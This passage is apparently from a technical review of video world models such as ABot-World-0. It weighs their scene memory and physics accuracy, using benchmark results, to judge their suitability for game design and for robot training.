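A designer might want the player to find a key in a blue house, unlock a gate across the village, and come back later to find the gate still open. The game then has to keep the house looking the same on every visit, keep the gate open while it is off screen, and record who has the key. ABot-World-0 can't be relied on to do any of these, because it discards old frames and keeps no list of objects.

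Models with better memory solve only part of the problem. HY-WorldPlay scored 0.947 for the scene's appearance on return, the best result in *WorldMemBench*. But it started only 31.7% of the requested events, so its worlds stay the same partly because little happens in them. LingBot-World scored highest for continuing events, at 0.808, but scored only 0.448 for the appearance of objects.

A model that reproduces a scene correctly the first time the camera returns may not do so on later returns, and a player in a village might walk past the same house dozens of times. When the camera turned away and back three times, the nine models' average score for object appearance fell by 0.229 between the first return and the third. Part of the decline came from the camera returning less accurately each time, but scene memory also fell in cases where the camera had clearly left and come back.

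The designer should therefore store the world outside the video model. A game engine is still the safest option, though the 3D scenes from ABot-3DWorld 0 can at least keep the buildings in place. CoDeR shows how a program and a video model might work together. The program stores the state of the gate and the location of the key, and the video model supplies only the appearance. After each stretch of video, the software projects the new colours back onto the 3D shapes, so the house is still blue on the next visit. In one demonstration, a cup under a running tap kept filling while the camera pointed elsewhere.

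CoDeR isn't ready to replace a game engine. Fang and colleagues show badly distorted hands and objects that pass through each other. ABot-World-0 is useful earlier in the process, when a designer wants to walk through a rough idea for a village before anyone builds it. The video can guide the artists, so it doesn't matter that the next session will generate a different village.

### Training or testing robots

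Robotics researchers need actions to have the correct physical effects, which convincing video doesn't guarantee. ABot-World-0 scored 61.7 for physics on WBench, the lowest of the Wan-based models trained for interactive use. Its controls are also unsuitable for most robots because they don't include joint angles, forces or speeds, and its output is video with no measurements of contact or distance.

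The tests by Hu and colleagues show how large the gap can be for other models. They ran the same actions in Unity, a commercial game engine with a physics simulator, and in each world model. In one scene, a rolling ball should hit a beam, topple it and set off a row of dominoes. Project Genie completed the whole chain in 3 of 15 runs. The same automatic judge accepted 13 of 15 recordings from Unity, so errors by the judge explain little of the difference. In most of the failures, individual steps still looked plausible.

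A billiards scene gave a similar result. Project Genie and Matrix-Game 2.0 moved the ball roughly where it should go, but their average errors in momentum and energy were 27% and 23%. The same measurement on Unity's own video had an error of 5%. A robot trained on such collisions could learn to push too hard or too gently.

A model can follow a command correctly and still have this problem. In a scene with a rolling mirrored ball, Project Genie and LingBot-World both moved almost exactly in the commanded direction, but what happened next differed substantially from what happened in the simulator. ABot-World-0's good control score and weak physics score on WBench may reflect the same problem.

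It is still unclear whether training in generated worlds helps real robots. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 benchmarks for robots, simulated agents and world models, and concluded that it isn't yet possible to tell whether world models give robots an advantage. Most of the benchmarks either run a robot's control program and count completed tasks, or rate a world model's predictions without acting on them. Only four turn predictions into actions, and only 11 explicitly compare a system that uses a world model with one that goes directly from camera pictures and instructions to movements.

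More specialized models have produced encouraging results. Tian and colleagues cite SuperMimic, in which humanoid robots learned whole-body control from short simulated sequences in a learned world model, using much less computation. That model was built for robot control, so its success is weak evidence of what a street-scene generator controlled with eight keys can do.

For tasks that involve contact, such as grasping or pushing, the researcher should use a physics simulator and check the results on the real machine. ABot-World-0 might be worth trying as a way to give a delivery robot's vision system more varied scenery, such as pavements in snow or at dusk, although nobody has shown that this works. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same control program for the same length of time, one with the generated video and the other with additional ordinary footage, and then run each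 on a robot along the same real streets.
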